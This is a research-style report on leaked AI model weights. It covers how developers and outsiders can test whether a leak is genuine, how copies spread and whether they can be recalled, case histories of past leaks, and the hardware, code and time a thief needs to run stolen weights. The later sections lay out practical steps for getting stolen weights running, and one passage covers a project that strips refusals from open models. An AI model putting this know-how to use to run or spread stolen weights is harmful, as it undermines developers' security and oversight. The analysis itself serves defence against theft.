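When someone publicly posts what they say are leaked weights, the developer hears about it almost at once but has to decide whether to believe it. There was little doubt about the LLaMA files, because the torrent included a personal download link that fetched the same models from Meta's own server. Other posts may contain random numbers, an open-weight model under a new name, or a real model from a different company. Each test below can rule out some of these. The times are rough estimates for a 1 TB file, assuming it downloads at 40 MB/s (the speed of Presser's LLaMA mirror) and the computer processes 1 GB a second.

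| Test | Who can do it | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's layout | The developer | Minutes | A forger may know or guess the layout |
| Compare checksums | The developer | Minutes if the host displays them, otherwise about 7 hours | Any change to the file spoils the match |
| Examine the statistics of the weights | Anyone | About an hour for a sample | Shows that training took place, but not who did it |
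| Look for a watermark | The developer | Probably minutes to hours | The developer must have put one in beforehand |
| Compare outputs | Anyone with enough hardware | About 7 hours to download, plus time to set up | The hosted version may differ from the leaked one |

A *checksum* is a short code that a program calculates from every bit of a file. Two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical. Hugging Face displays checksums for large files, so a developer with a good inventory of its own checksums may be able to confirm a leak without downloading anything. A mismatch is only weak evidence that a leak is fake, because changing a single bit changes the checksum. Quantising a genuine model, or just dividing it into different files, will produce checksums that aren't in the developer's inventory.

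Statistical patterns in the weights survive such changes better. Training produces patterns that random numbers lack. In a trained model's vocabulary table, for instance, the numbers for "cat" are usually closer to those for "dog" than to those for "invoice". An outsider can check a small part of the file for such patterns, and can compare the weights with those of well-known open models to see whether somebody has relabelled one.

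A *watermark* is a faint pattern that the developer adds to the weights and can later look for. Brown and colleagues compared several defences against theft and found this one the most promising because it is cheap and reasonably robust to changes. If each internal copy has its own pattern, a match can also show which copy leaked, and so where to begin the investigation.

Comparing outputs comes closest to showing whether the file works like the real model. A developer can give the original and the suspect file the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each next word. This needs very little text. Rinberg and colleagues cite a method that reliably distinguishes a model from its own 4-bit quantised version within 300 tokens. A test that sensitive might reject a genuine model that the leaker had quantised, so the developer has to look for a resemblance too close for an unrelated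 model rather than an exact match.

Outsiders have a harder job because they can usually see only the hosted model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues point out that statistical tests on answers alone can establish only that two models behave similarly. A forger could come closer to passing these tests by fine-tuning an open model on the real model's answers.

### The alleged Anthropic checkpoint

These tests can be applied to a post from around 1 November 2026. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, offered what the user called a copy of Anthropic's next model, taken before training had finished. It supposedly had about 14 trillion four-bit weights in 114 layers. The upload was to comprise 772 files totalling 7.72 TB, and the page's FAQ said it was still under way. Hugging Face showed 5,846 downloads. That many full copies would total 45 million gigabytes, and the counter generally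 registers requests for small files such as the configuration, so far fewer people probably got the whole model.

The reported size is at least consistent with the claimed number of weights. Hugging Face listed 6.8 trillion weights, about half the number claimed, but it may have been counting bytes that each held two 4-bit weights, which would give 13.6 trillion. The format also uses one extra byte for every 16 weights, which brings the total to 7.65 TB and leaves a little room for parts stored more precisely. But a forger who knew the format could easily have calculated the right size.

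Most of burner22's own evidence has the same problem. The name "numbat" appears in a comment in the Claude Code source that leaked in March 2026, so by November anybody could have used it. burner22 also wrote that the architecture was what people would expect of such a model, but somebody faking the files could have guessed it. The more technical claims were that every file decoded correctly and that all the sizes and counts agreed with each other. Random numbers saved in the right format would also pass these checks, so they show only that the files are well formed, not whether they contain a trained model or whose it is.

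Outsiders could have run more useful tests. The first file was about 10 GB and would have taken about four minutes to download at 40 MB/s. If it held the vocabulary table, as the first file often does, an outsider could have checked it for signs of training the same afternoon. The whole model would have taken about 54 hours to download. burner22 estimated that holding it in memory would take around 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but a patient tester could have read the weights from disk one layer at a time. At 5 GB a second, one pass through the file takes about 26 minutes, which is enough to measure how well the model predicts a page of text. The tester could then have compared the result with what burner22 supplied as the supposed end of the training log. A forger would find it very hard to make random or borrowed weights pass that test.

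Comparing the copy's answers with a hosted model's would have been less useful, because Anthropic had not released the model and burner22 said this copy had not been trained for conversation. If so, it would have continued text, as LLaMA did, instead of answering questions.

Anthropic was in a much better position to judge. Its engineers would know within minutes whether they had ever trained a model like the one the page described, with 114 layers and 1,224 "experts" (separate blocks of weights). But it had reason to say little in public, because confirming the leak, or claiming copyright to have the files removed, would show everyone with a copy that it was worth keeping.

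Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed the leak, which remained unverified in early December 2026. It was probably a hoax. burner22 refused to say where the files came from, and the page contained no sample of the model's writing, which would have been more persuasive than matching file sizes. The missing sample is not conclusive, because a real leaker might have lacked the hardware to produce one. But someone who had never had access to Anthropic's systems could have produced everything burner22 did offer.

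## Judging whether the copies can still be recalled

A developer that has confirmed a leak must choose between trying to get every copy back and preparing for somebody to use the model. Recall is possible only while someone with the power to compel deletion can find and reach each copy. Courts, police forces, employers and hosting companies each have some of this power, but over different people and places. Whether recall is still possible therefore depends much more on who holds the copies than on how many there are.

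Suppose a developer has lent its weights to 40 companies under contract. It knows where all 40 copies are and can sue a company that won't delete its copy. Then an employee at one of the companies sends the file to an anonymous account abroad. There are still only 41 copies, but the developer can no longer recall them all because it doesn't know who holds the new one.

A developer can never fully prove that leaked weights can still be recalled. Someone who deletes the file in front of a lawyer may have another copy at home, and there may be holders the developer doesn't know about. The developer can sometimes prove that recall is no longer possible, for example by watching strangers share the complete file.

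### The arithmetic of copying and deleting

At one gigabit per second, a 1 TB file takes about 2.2 hours to copy and a 10 TB file about 22 hours. If everyone who has the file keeps sending it to new people, one at a time, at that speed, the number of copies of the 1 TB file doubles every 2.2 hours and passes 1,000 within a day. In the same time, the 10 TB file goes from one copy to two. This is close to a worst case, because real downloaders often stop sharing early and many home connections upload far more slowly. The developer therefore has more time before copies of a larger file multiply.

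If *N* people hold copies and each independently deletes theirs with probability *q*, the chance that no copy survives is *q*^*N*.

| Independent holders | Each deletes with probability 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Effectively zero | 0.7% | 61% |

If 500 people hold copies and each has a 99% chance of complying with a recall, at least one copy almost certainly remains. For an even chance of recalling every copy, each holder's chance of complying would have to be about 99.86%, which seems unachievable among strangers who went looking for a leaked file.

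Holders also differ in how likely they are to delete their copies, and the chance of full recall is the product of their individual probabilities. If 500 contract partners each have a 99.99% chance of deleting their copy, the chance that no copy survives is 95%. If one more person has a copy and only a 1% chance of deleting it, the chance of full recall drops to just under 1%. A developer with limited time should therefore look for the holder least likely to comply before collecting signed assurances from the others.

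Assuming independence can make recall look harder than it is. If all 500 copies sit on one hosting platform, they count as one holder, because the platform can remove them all with a single decision. In 2023, for example, Meta had 403 GitHub repositories taken offline with one notice. The useful number is how many separate decisions it would take to remove every copy. Each copy already downloaded to someone's own machine adds another decision, and the platform usually can't identify for the developer everyone who downloaded one.

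### How a torrent outlives its first uploader

People downloading a torrent, such as the one for LLaMA, pass pieces to each other before they have the whole file. Someone who has the whole file and keeps sharing it is called a *seed*. Once the first uploader has sent out every piece, the people still connected may have a complete copy between them, even if no one person has one. If they do, they can all finish the download even if the first uploader leaves or the police seize the uploader's computer.

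A torrent often doesn't need its first uploader for long. *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven* (2010) found that the most active publishers typically stayed for a few hours, and that publishers could leave once enough other people were seeding. Publishers of fake files had to stay because nobody else seeded them. If a torrent survives after its uploader leaves, that is weak evidence that other people think the file is worth having.

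Whether downloaders can complete a file without its original publisher depends heavily on how popular the file is. In the simulations in *Estimating Self-Sustainability in Peer-to-Peer Swarming Systems* (2010), when one new downloader arrived each minute for a small file, the downloaders had all of its pieces between them only about a tenth of the time and needed the publisher the rest of the time. With eight arrivals a minute, they hardly ever needed the publisher. At a given rate of arrivals, downloaders of larger files relied less on the publisher, probably because larger files take longer to download, so more people are connected at once. These results don't carry over directly to a frontier model, since a 10 TB file would attract far fewer downloaders than a film.

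Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues (2009), in *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, measured 46,000 torrents with 29 million users and found that 38% became unavailable within the first month. This was often temporary. Files repeatedly disappeared and came back, and 23.5% of the downloaders in a torrent without a seed could still finish. Even when a torrent stops working, the file stays on the disks of people who completed the download, and any of them can start sharing it again years later.

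*Heterogeneous download times in bandwidth-homogeneous BitTorrent swarms* (2021) points to better survival. In ten consecutive days of data from one torrent site, most groups of sharers were very small, a few were 1,000 times larger than average, and even groups of fewer than five people usually included a seed. The two results are compatible because counting the groups active on a given day leaves out most of those that have already died. For a leak, they suggest that the first week's crowd will shrink to a handful of people, who will often be enough to keep the weights available.

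*LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only torrent archive whose operators want open models to outlast the sites that host them. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains, which directly addresses the decay that Kaune and colleagues measured. At the end of November 2026 the archive listed 33 items totalling about 936 GB, nearly all of them versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. It is still small, and a single leaked model of 1 TB would more than double its size.

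### Leaks and a withdrawn release, 2022 to 2024

Developers reacted differently in the public cases, but in each case copies had reached strangers before the developer could have recalled them.

| Model | First known spread | Developer's response | What stayed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | 24 GitHub repositories involved by 30 November | Takedown notice to GitHub | The notice did not reach the files behind the download links |
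| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | Hugging Face and 4chan on the same day | Asked for attribution | The original a year later, derivatives in 2026 |
| WizardLM 2, April 2024 | Re-uploaded within hours | Microsoft deleted its own copy | Other people's uploads |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 4chan, about a day or less before release | Released the model as planned | The official version |

NovelAI is a service that generates stories and pictures. Its developer, Anlatan (2022), sent GitHub a notice on 30 November, about eight weeks after the leak, naming one repository and 23 copies of it. The repository's front page linked to the leaked software, and its name advertised a version for graphics cards with little memory. Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. GitHub gave some or all of the repositories' owners a chance to make changes before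 it disabled anything. The developer was therefore still dealing with links to the files two months after the leak, and being caught had not stopped at least one of the people posting them.

Mistral, a French AI company, hardly tried to recall its model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* dates the upload to about 28 January 2024, when a user called Miqu Dev posted it on Hugging Face and somebody linked to it on 4chan. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral could probably have recalled the model before the employee posted it, since it knew its customers and could have enforced its agreements with them, but by the end of that day it was too late.

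Mensch proposed an edit to the leaker's page, with the comment "Might consider attribution", but did not demand the files' removal. The page's history, in miqudev, *miqu-1-70b*, shows that the edit was made. The three files, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, were still listed about a year later. By then other people had changed the model in ways that make it harder to find by comparing checksums. For example, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* describes a larger model built by interleaving miqu's layers with copies of themselves. That model was still on Hugging Face in August 2026. A commercial host also offered *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0* and stated on its page that the model derives from a leaked one. Because Mistral let the files stay, the case shows what happens without legal pressure, but not whether a takedown would have worked.

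Microsoft published WizardLM 2 deliberately, then withdrew it after a few hours because its researchers had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft noticed the mistake itself, controlled the original page and acted the same day, but that was not fast enough to prevent copies.

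Llama 3.1 405B is the largest of the four. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gives its size as almost 820 GB, and NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* gives 763.84 GB. The figures match if the smaller one is in gigabytes of 2^30 bytes, which many programs use. At one gigabit per second, somebody could have downloaded the model in under two hours.

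The files apparently came from a Hugging Face repository whose owner didn't make it private in time. The owner removed it, but somebody had already archived the download links. Meta released the model on 23 July, the same day that NewBeeNLP dates the leak, so early downloaders gained only a few hours and nobody had reason to pursue them. The leak still shows that very large files can spread before anyone stops them, since 0.8 TB of data got from an ordinary repository onto 4chan before the owner could react.

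### The Claude Code leak of 31 March 2026

Anthropic's response to the leak of its programming assistant is the best-documented recent attempt to recall a leaked AI product, and it shows what takedowns can do when the developer acts quickly. The leak involved no weights, as Nolan (2026) confirmed the same day in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

On 31 March Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with an internal debugging file of about 60 MB, which Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, soon noticed. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source code files on Anthropic's own cloud storage. Anthropic called it a packaging mistake, not a security breach. It had made a similar mistake in February 2025 with an early version of Claude Code. Within hours, before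 Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88, people had put the code on GitHub and started to analyze it.

Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice. GitHub users can copy a repository with a click, and the site tracks which original each copy descends from. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed most copies infringed as much as the main repository. Because there were more than 100 copies, GitHub disabled the main repository and all its copies, over 8,100 repositories in total, as it had done for Meta.

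Many of the 8,100 repositories contained nothing secret. The takedown also affected developers who had copied Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which contains examples and documentation. One had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the assistant. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, acknowledged on 2 April that this was unintentional. By then Anthropic had cut the request back. It took only hours to reduce it to one repository and 96 copies, about 1.2% of what GitHub had disabled, and the rest could go back online (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*).

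The larger number is still the usual measure of the leak. Jenkins puts 8,100 notices in her title, but her own figures make that unlikely, since GitHub received only 2,661 such notices in all of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of the code removed. If most of those repositories didn't contain the leaked code, nobody has a good count of the ones that did. The security company Trend Micro put the number in the thousands, while Anthropic's final request listed 97.

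The takedown worked on GitHub, whatever the true count. The copies Anthropic named went offline within about a day, and PiunikaWeb found the leaked files harder to locate afterwards. By then, criminals were using the demand for the files to spread malware. GitHub also could not delete copies people had saved on their own computers.

It was also too late to keep the program's design secret. Overnight, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to rewrite the program's core in another language, Python. Jin published the result as Claw-Code, which gathered 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still there on 30 April. It is unclear whether the rewrite is legal. Jenkins thinks it may infringe Anthropic's copyright as a derivative of its code, but she also doubts that copyright protects code written largely by an AI. Anthropic reportedly used Claude Code to write about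 90% of the program.

Model weights would not have spread the way the leaked Claude Code source did. At one gigabit per second, the 60 MB source file takes about half a second to copy, while 1 TB of weights takes a little over two hours. The file also fits in an ordinary repository for free, and anybody who can program can read it without special hardware. Programmers can replace every line of a program and keep what it does, but nobody can rewrite a trained model like that. People can merge it with other models or fine-tune it, as they did with miqu, but they still need a copy of the weights to start from. The hours it took Claude Code to spread are therefore a poor estimate for a frontier model. A day or several days until the first complete copies would be more realistic.

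### When few people have the weights

In all these cases somebody wanted the files to spread. If a thief hoards the weights instead, there may be only one outside copy for years. If the thief is an employee who took a drive home, and the police can search the house, that copy could be recovered at any point in those years.

How long a recall remains possible depends on how well the thief keeps the secret. If there is a 10% chance each year that the thief sells the file, gives it away or loses it to another intruder, the chance that it is still in one place after five years is 59%. Those odds would justify a patient investigation rather than a public alarm, since publicity might tempt the thief to sell while the file still has value. But this matters only if the authorities can reach the thief. A copy on a foreign government's computers cannot be recalled, however well that government guards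 it, and the developer can only hope that no one else gets it.

Very large files also depend on a few hosts. The Heretic Project, whose software removes refusals from open-weight models, published an assessment of its own weak points in 2026. The project's source code was on GitHub in the United States, with a mirror in Germany. Almost all its models were on Hugging Face, an American company, though people had uploaded a few to ModelScope in China. The project later put its software on IPFS, a network in which volunteers' computers store and serve files, so that no one company can take them offline. Those releases are only 200 to 300 kilobytes each, so volunteers can store them far more easily than a model of several terabytes.

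This gives a developer some leverage over a leak of that size, because most people would look for it in the same few places. The developer has less leverage if one of those places is in a country that won't cooperate. People with large disks can also still share the model by torrent, and a 10 TB model fits on a few consumer drives. Size reduces the number of holders, perhaps from thousands to dozens, but even if there are only ten and each complies with probability 90%, the table above gives a 65% chance that a copy survives.

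### Whether legal pressure slows the spread

Legal pressure can still be worthwhile after the window has closed if it reduces or delays access to the model. Most of the measurements come from film piracy. *Movie Pirates of the Caribbean* (2018) examined whether file-hosting sites deleted videos after copyright complaints. Some sites deleted more than 75% within a month, and others responded much less. If ten separate sites each held one copy and had a 75% chance of deleting it, all ten copies would disappear only about 6% of the time. A month is also far too slow for a model that people can download in hours. However, the complaints in the study went to search engines and other third parties, so a host may act sooner if the developer contacts it directly.

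Messaging services can act faster. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026) followed reports of film piracy on Telegram for up to two weeks. Of the channels the researchers reported, 524 disappeared, and Telegram confirmed removing 309 of them. The researchers think it probably removed most of the others too, since such channels otherwise tend to last for years. In other cases Telegram deleted individual posts and left the channel up. Rights holders caused part of the delay. Five of the 14 publishers that replied to the researchers asked for one batch of reports every 24 hours because individual alerts could overwhelm them. A developer whose weights had just leaked would have to handle each report as it came in.

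Hosts don't always act, even on material that breaks their own rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones up. In July the platform had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Hosts would probably respond faster to a leaked model, because its owner would complain. But the owner would first have to find the altered copies, which could take a while among thousands of renamed and modified models.

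The closest case to a recall of altered weights is a notice that Meta reportedly sent to the Heretic Project in 2026. The only available account, Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, is a machine-written summary of the project's post, so the details are uncertain. According to the summary, a company acting for Meta objected to the project's altered versions of Llama, and the project removed all of them from the repositories it controlled. The notice did not apply to people who had already downloaded those versions, or to other people's altered Llama models.

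The project also reacted by making itself harder to pressure. Along with the removal, it announced the German mirror and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider. The project might have done so anyway, so it is hard to say how much Meta lost by seeking the removal. Still, a developer that sends notices about minor copies may be able to reach fewer hosts when it needs to contain a serious leak.

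Takedowns probably slow the spread among casual users. They remove the links that most people follow, and the simulations of torrents suggest that a file with fewer new downloaders depends longer on the person who first posted it. A notice in the first hours, while that person may still have the only complete copy, could therefore achieve much more than Anlatan's did after eight weeks. An early notice would do little to stop a state or criminal group that was watching for the leak, because the group would start downloading in the first hour and would not need the link again.

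## Estimating when the holder can run the model

If nobody can recover a leaked copy, the time left to prepare depends on how soon its holder can run the model. The holder needs all the weights, a tokenizer and configuration, code that matches the model's design, enough memory and processors, and people who can make it all work together. A thief who took only the weights lacks everything else, but most of it is public, cheap or for rent.

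In its study of how to secure model weights, RAND (2024) named only two prerequisites for abusing them. One is computing power for inference, which RAND estimated to cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. The other is the model's *architecture*, the design that determines how a program combines the weights. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. It gave these prerequisites as a reason to concentrate on weights, but did not test them or estimate how long either would take to meet.

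### What a thief has and lacks

Large models come in many files. The full version of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fills 33 files in *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, a release by Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open models. Someone missing one of those files would lack about 23 billion weights, probably two or three layers. People who duplicated and rearranged miqu's layers still got working models, so such a gap might damage a model without making it useless, though a missing vocabulary table would be much worse.

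The *tokenizer* is the list that assigns a number to each word or part of a word. Without it, the holder doesn't know which number stands for "cat". The *configuration* records settings that the weights alone don't always reveal. For example, a table's 8,192 columns might be divided into 64 blocks of 128 or 128 blocks of 64. Both files are tiny and usually stored with the weights, so a thief will often have them. Some developers also publish their tokenizers.

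The holder is more likely to lack code that matches the model. In *GLM-5.2-mxfp4 fails to load on mlx-lm / oMLX*, yanzhe127 reported getting the error "Missing 285 parameters" when trying to run GLM-5.2 on an Apple computer. The error lists five parameters for each of 57 layers, all belonging to an index that picks out which earlier parts of the text to consult. According to NVIDIA (2026), GLM-5.2 uses a method called IndexShare, and NVIDIA's page cites a paper on reusing one layer's index in others. The 57 layers most likely have no index of their own, so the file was probably complete and the software did not yet support the new design.

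A thief with an undocumented model would get the same kind of error without NVIDIA's page to explain it. The file shows which layers lack an index, which partly supports RAND. It doesn't show where those layers get one instead, but an engineer would have only a few plausible answers to try and could recognize a wrong one by its gibberish output.

An intruder who reaches a server that runs the model may also be able to take the developer's inference code, but that code may not suit the holder's hardware. burner22, who posted the alleged Anthropic model, estimated how many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips it would need, and a holder with NVIDIA cards would have to adapt code written for Trainium2. AI coding assistants shorten this work considerably. Sigrid Jin used one to rewrite the core of Claude Code in a night, though Jin had the original code to work from.

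### Encryption and approved hardware

Encryption could matter more than all of these. A thief who copies an encrypted model from storage can't run it without the key. But a program has to decrypt the weights to use them. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper about models on small devices, describes decrypting a model while loading it into memory, just before use, which takes some extra computing. An intruder who can read that memory gets the decrypted weights.

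*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a version for AI inference in which the hardware isolates the memory that holds the model, and a cryptographic check called *attestation* proves which software is running. A developer can then withhold the key from any machine that fails the check. The company OPAQUE has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. However, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the lock would hold against a thief.

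RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links to protect models against the most advanced states. These sites would make theft harder but do nothing about a decrypted copy that had already leaked.

None of these measures delays the holder by a predictable number of days. If the protection works, the holder can't run the model at all, but if the thief took decrypted weights, the protection causes no delay. An investigator should therefore find out early whether the thief took the weights from storage or from a running machine, and whether the thief also took any keys.

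### How much memory the model needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights equals their file size, which is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. The largest LLaMA model needs 130 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight and about 33 GB at 4 bits (half a byte).

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LLaMA | 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |
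| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.5 TB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| The alleged Anthropic model | 14 trillion | 28 TB | 14 TB | 7 TB |

Actual 4-bit files are somewhat bigger because they also contain scaling factors and store some tables at higher precision. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here, but your Mac probably can’t run them*.

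A server with eight H200s, data-centre processors with 141 GB of memory each, has 1,128 GB in total. A trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight takes up 1,000 GB, leaving 128 GB. The program running the model needs this memory to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, to avoid recomputing them. In LLaMA's design, they take up 2 × *L* × *d* × *b* bytes per token, where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of each layer and *b* is the number of bytes per stored value. The largest LLaMA has 80 layers of width 8,192. At two bytes per value, that makes 2.6 MB per token, or 5.4 GB for its longest possible conversation, 2,048 tokens. The remaining 128 GB would hold about 24 such conversations. Newer designs store much less per token but allow much longer conversations, up to a million tokens for GLM-5.2.

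A machine can have enough memory to load a model but too little to use it, because processing requests takes additional working memory. A user who asked *How did you run this on 512GB mac studio?* had loaded a compressed GLM-5.2, but the process crashed on the first request, apparently because the machine ran out of memory.

Heavier compression lets the model fit on cheaper machines. Unsloth's "1-bit" GLM-5.2 is about 211 GB, 86% smaller than the original. Despite its name, it averages a little over two bits per weight. In Unsloth's own tests, its top choice for the next token seems to match the original's about 76% of the time, compared with about 82% for the 2-bit version. Unsloth calls its best 4-bit version generally lossless. A different token often just words the same answer differently, so 76% agreement doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers are wrong. In a long program, though,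 one wrong token can cause errors in everything after it.

### One working copy

Whether a copy is usable also depends on how fast it runs. GLM-5.2 generated an average of 43,000 tokens per task in the main benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). A privately owned machine can take hours to generate that many.

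One owner ran a 4-bit version on a workstation with two 96 GB graphics cards and 512 GB of ordinary memory, according to a log on Unsloth's page. SlavikF used a single gaming card and kept most of the model in ordinary memory (*Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*). korpy spread the model over four small desktop machines (*GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*). Unsloth gives a speed for the smallest version on a Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer (*1-bit GLM-5.2 GGUF vs. Claude 4.8 Opus vs. GPT-5.5*).

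| Machine | Version | Tokens per second | Time to generate 43,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation with two 96 GB cards | 4-bit | 3.0 | 4 hours |
| Computer with one gaming card | 3-bit | 4.2 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Four small desktop machines | 4-bit | 6.3 | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| Mac Studio with 256 GB | 1-bit | 21.6 | 33 minutes |

These times don't include reading the prompt. On the workstation, loading the model took about two and a half minutes, and reading a 12,000-token prompt took almost three more. Any of these machines would be fast enough for someone with a few questions, but all would be too slow for an attacker who wanted to try hundreds of approaches in a day.

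Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* lists a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory at about $14,000 and four rented A100s, an older type of data-centre card, at $5.96 an hour. At those prices, somebody could rent the cards continuously for more than three months before the Mac became cheaper. Thunder Compute rents out such cards, so it has an interest in the comparison.

### A service for many users or agents

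The table below compares the cost of one slow copy with that of larger installations. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median rental prices for November 2026 of $4.61 an hour for an H200 and $7.99 for a B200, a newer processor. The server purchase prices come from third-party estimates collected by IntuitionLabs and exclude electricity, cooling and staff.

| Purpose | Hardware | To buy | To rent |
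|---|---|---|---|
| One user of a heavily compressed model | Mac Studio, or four rented A100s | About $14,000 | $6 an hour |
| A good copy of a trillion-weight model | Eight H200s | $320,000–420,000 | $37 an hour, $27,000 a month |
| A service for about a thousand agents | 64 B200s | $3.2–4 million | $511 an hour, $373,000 a month |

The last row uses 64 processors, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. The weights alone would fit on 12 H200s, so the recommendation must be meant for serving many requests efficiently. A thief could use fewer processors and accept lower speeds.

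Hosting prices give a rough idea of how many agents a server can support. Almost all the companies that hosted GLM-5.2 in June charged $4.40 per million output tokens, according to Willison. To cover a cost of $37 an hour from output alone, a server with eight H200s would have to generate 8.4 million tokens an hour, or about 2,300 a second. That is enough for about 115 agents that each write 20 tokens a second continuously. A thousand such agents would need about 70 H200s. Human users spend most of their time reading or doing something else, so a server can support more of them. If one in twenty is waiting for an answer at any moment, one server could handle about 2,300 users. The companies also charge for input, and some may be selling at a loss, so these estimates could easily be off by a factor of three.

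The hardware may also be hard to find. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings and 30% of listings for the older H100, though many of the others gave no stock information. The median price for the newest group of processors also rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because newer models joined the group. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour, which would raise the monthly bill for 64 of them to about $445,000.

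A wealthy thief may still have to wait for more processors after getting the first copy to work, because one server is much easier to get than eight or nine that can work together.

### Timing evidence from open-weight releases

Open-weight releases are the best available evidence of how fast people can get a large model running. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The next day, Willison found nine providers offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Z.ai may have been one of them, but most must have been independent. By 18 June, Unsloth had published its compressed versions, and the owner of the workstation had one running. NVIDIA added the model to its hosted service on 2 July, 16 days after the release.

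Kimi K3 has almost four times as many weights as GLM-5.2. Moonshot published it on the evening of 26 July, US time, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*, and Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* was online by 29 July. Independent companies also began to host it, but it is unclear when the first did so, or when someone first ran it on a privately owned machine. Even if compressed as much as Unsloth's smallest version of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 would take up nearly 800 GB, more than any machine in the table of speeds could hold. According to Thunder Compute, older H100 and H200 GPUs can load the weights but run more slowly because they have to convert them from their native format while running.

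In 2023, someone ran the largest LLaMA model on a rented GPU just under three days after the weights were first posted. For GLM-5.2, which is more than ten times as large, the interval was at most about two days. Better software and bigger machines seem to have made up for the growth in model size, at least for people who had those machines ready.

A thief would usually need longer. Some of the work on GLM-5.2 probably took place before its release, so counting from the release date would understate how long it took. Unsloth thanks Z.ai for "day-zero access" on its page for *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a smaller model in the same family, and it had similar access to GLM-5, the first model in the series. Z.ai also based GLM-5.2 on GLM-5.1, so developers could adapt much of the existing software. The hosting companies could ask Z.ai for help, which a thief can't do.

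Most thieves would therefore need at least a day or two, and a well-prepared one might need little more than that. If the transfer takes 30 days, the thief can rent machines and write the code in that time, perhaps testing it with the configuration and the first few files. The first run could then come within hours of the last file's arrival.

### Whether computing power or know-how is the real limit

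Stella Biderman called hardware the main constraint on using LLaMA in 2023. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes a more general argument for the same view. If developers stopped increasing the computing power they use for training and let models do a hundred times more computing when they answer (inference), a thief would save only the cost of training and would still have to pay for all the inference. The training cost for a model of fixed ability also falls about fourfold each year. For anyone running the model on the scale of a leading commercial service, inference would be by far the larger cost.

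Models seem to be using more inference. GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 tokens per benchmark task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. But most people who steal a model probably don't want to run a large commercial service. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. At $4.40 per million tokens, $78 million would buy nearly 18 trillion tokens. A thief who wanted 10 billion tokens, enough for about 230,000 tasks like those in the benchmark, would pay about $44,000. Computing power is therefore only a minor obstacle to attacking a few hundred companies, although it is a serious one for a thief who wants to serve millions of people.

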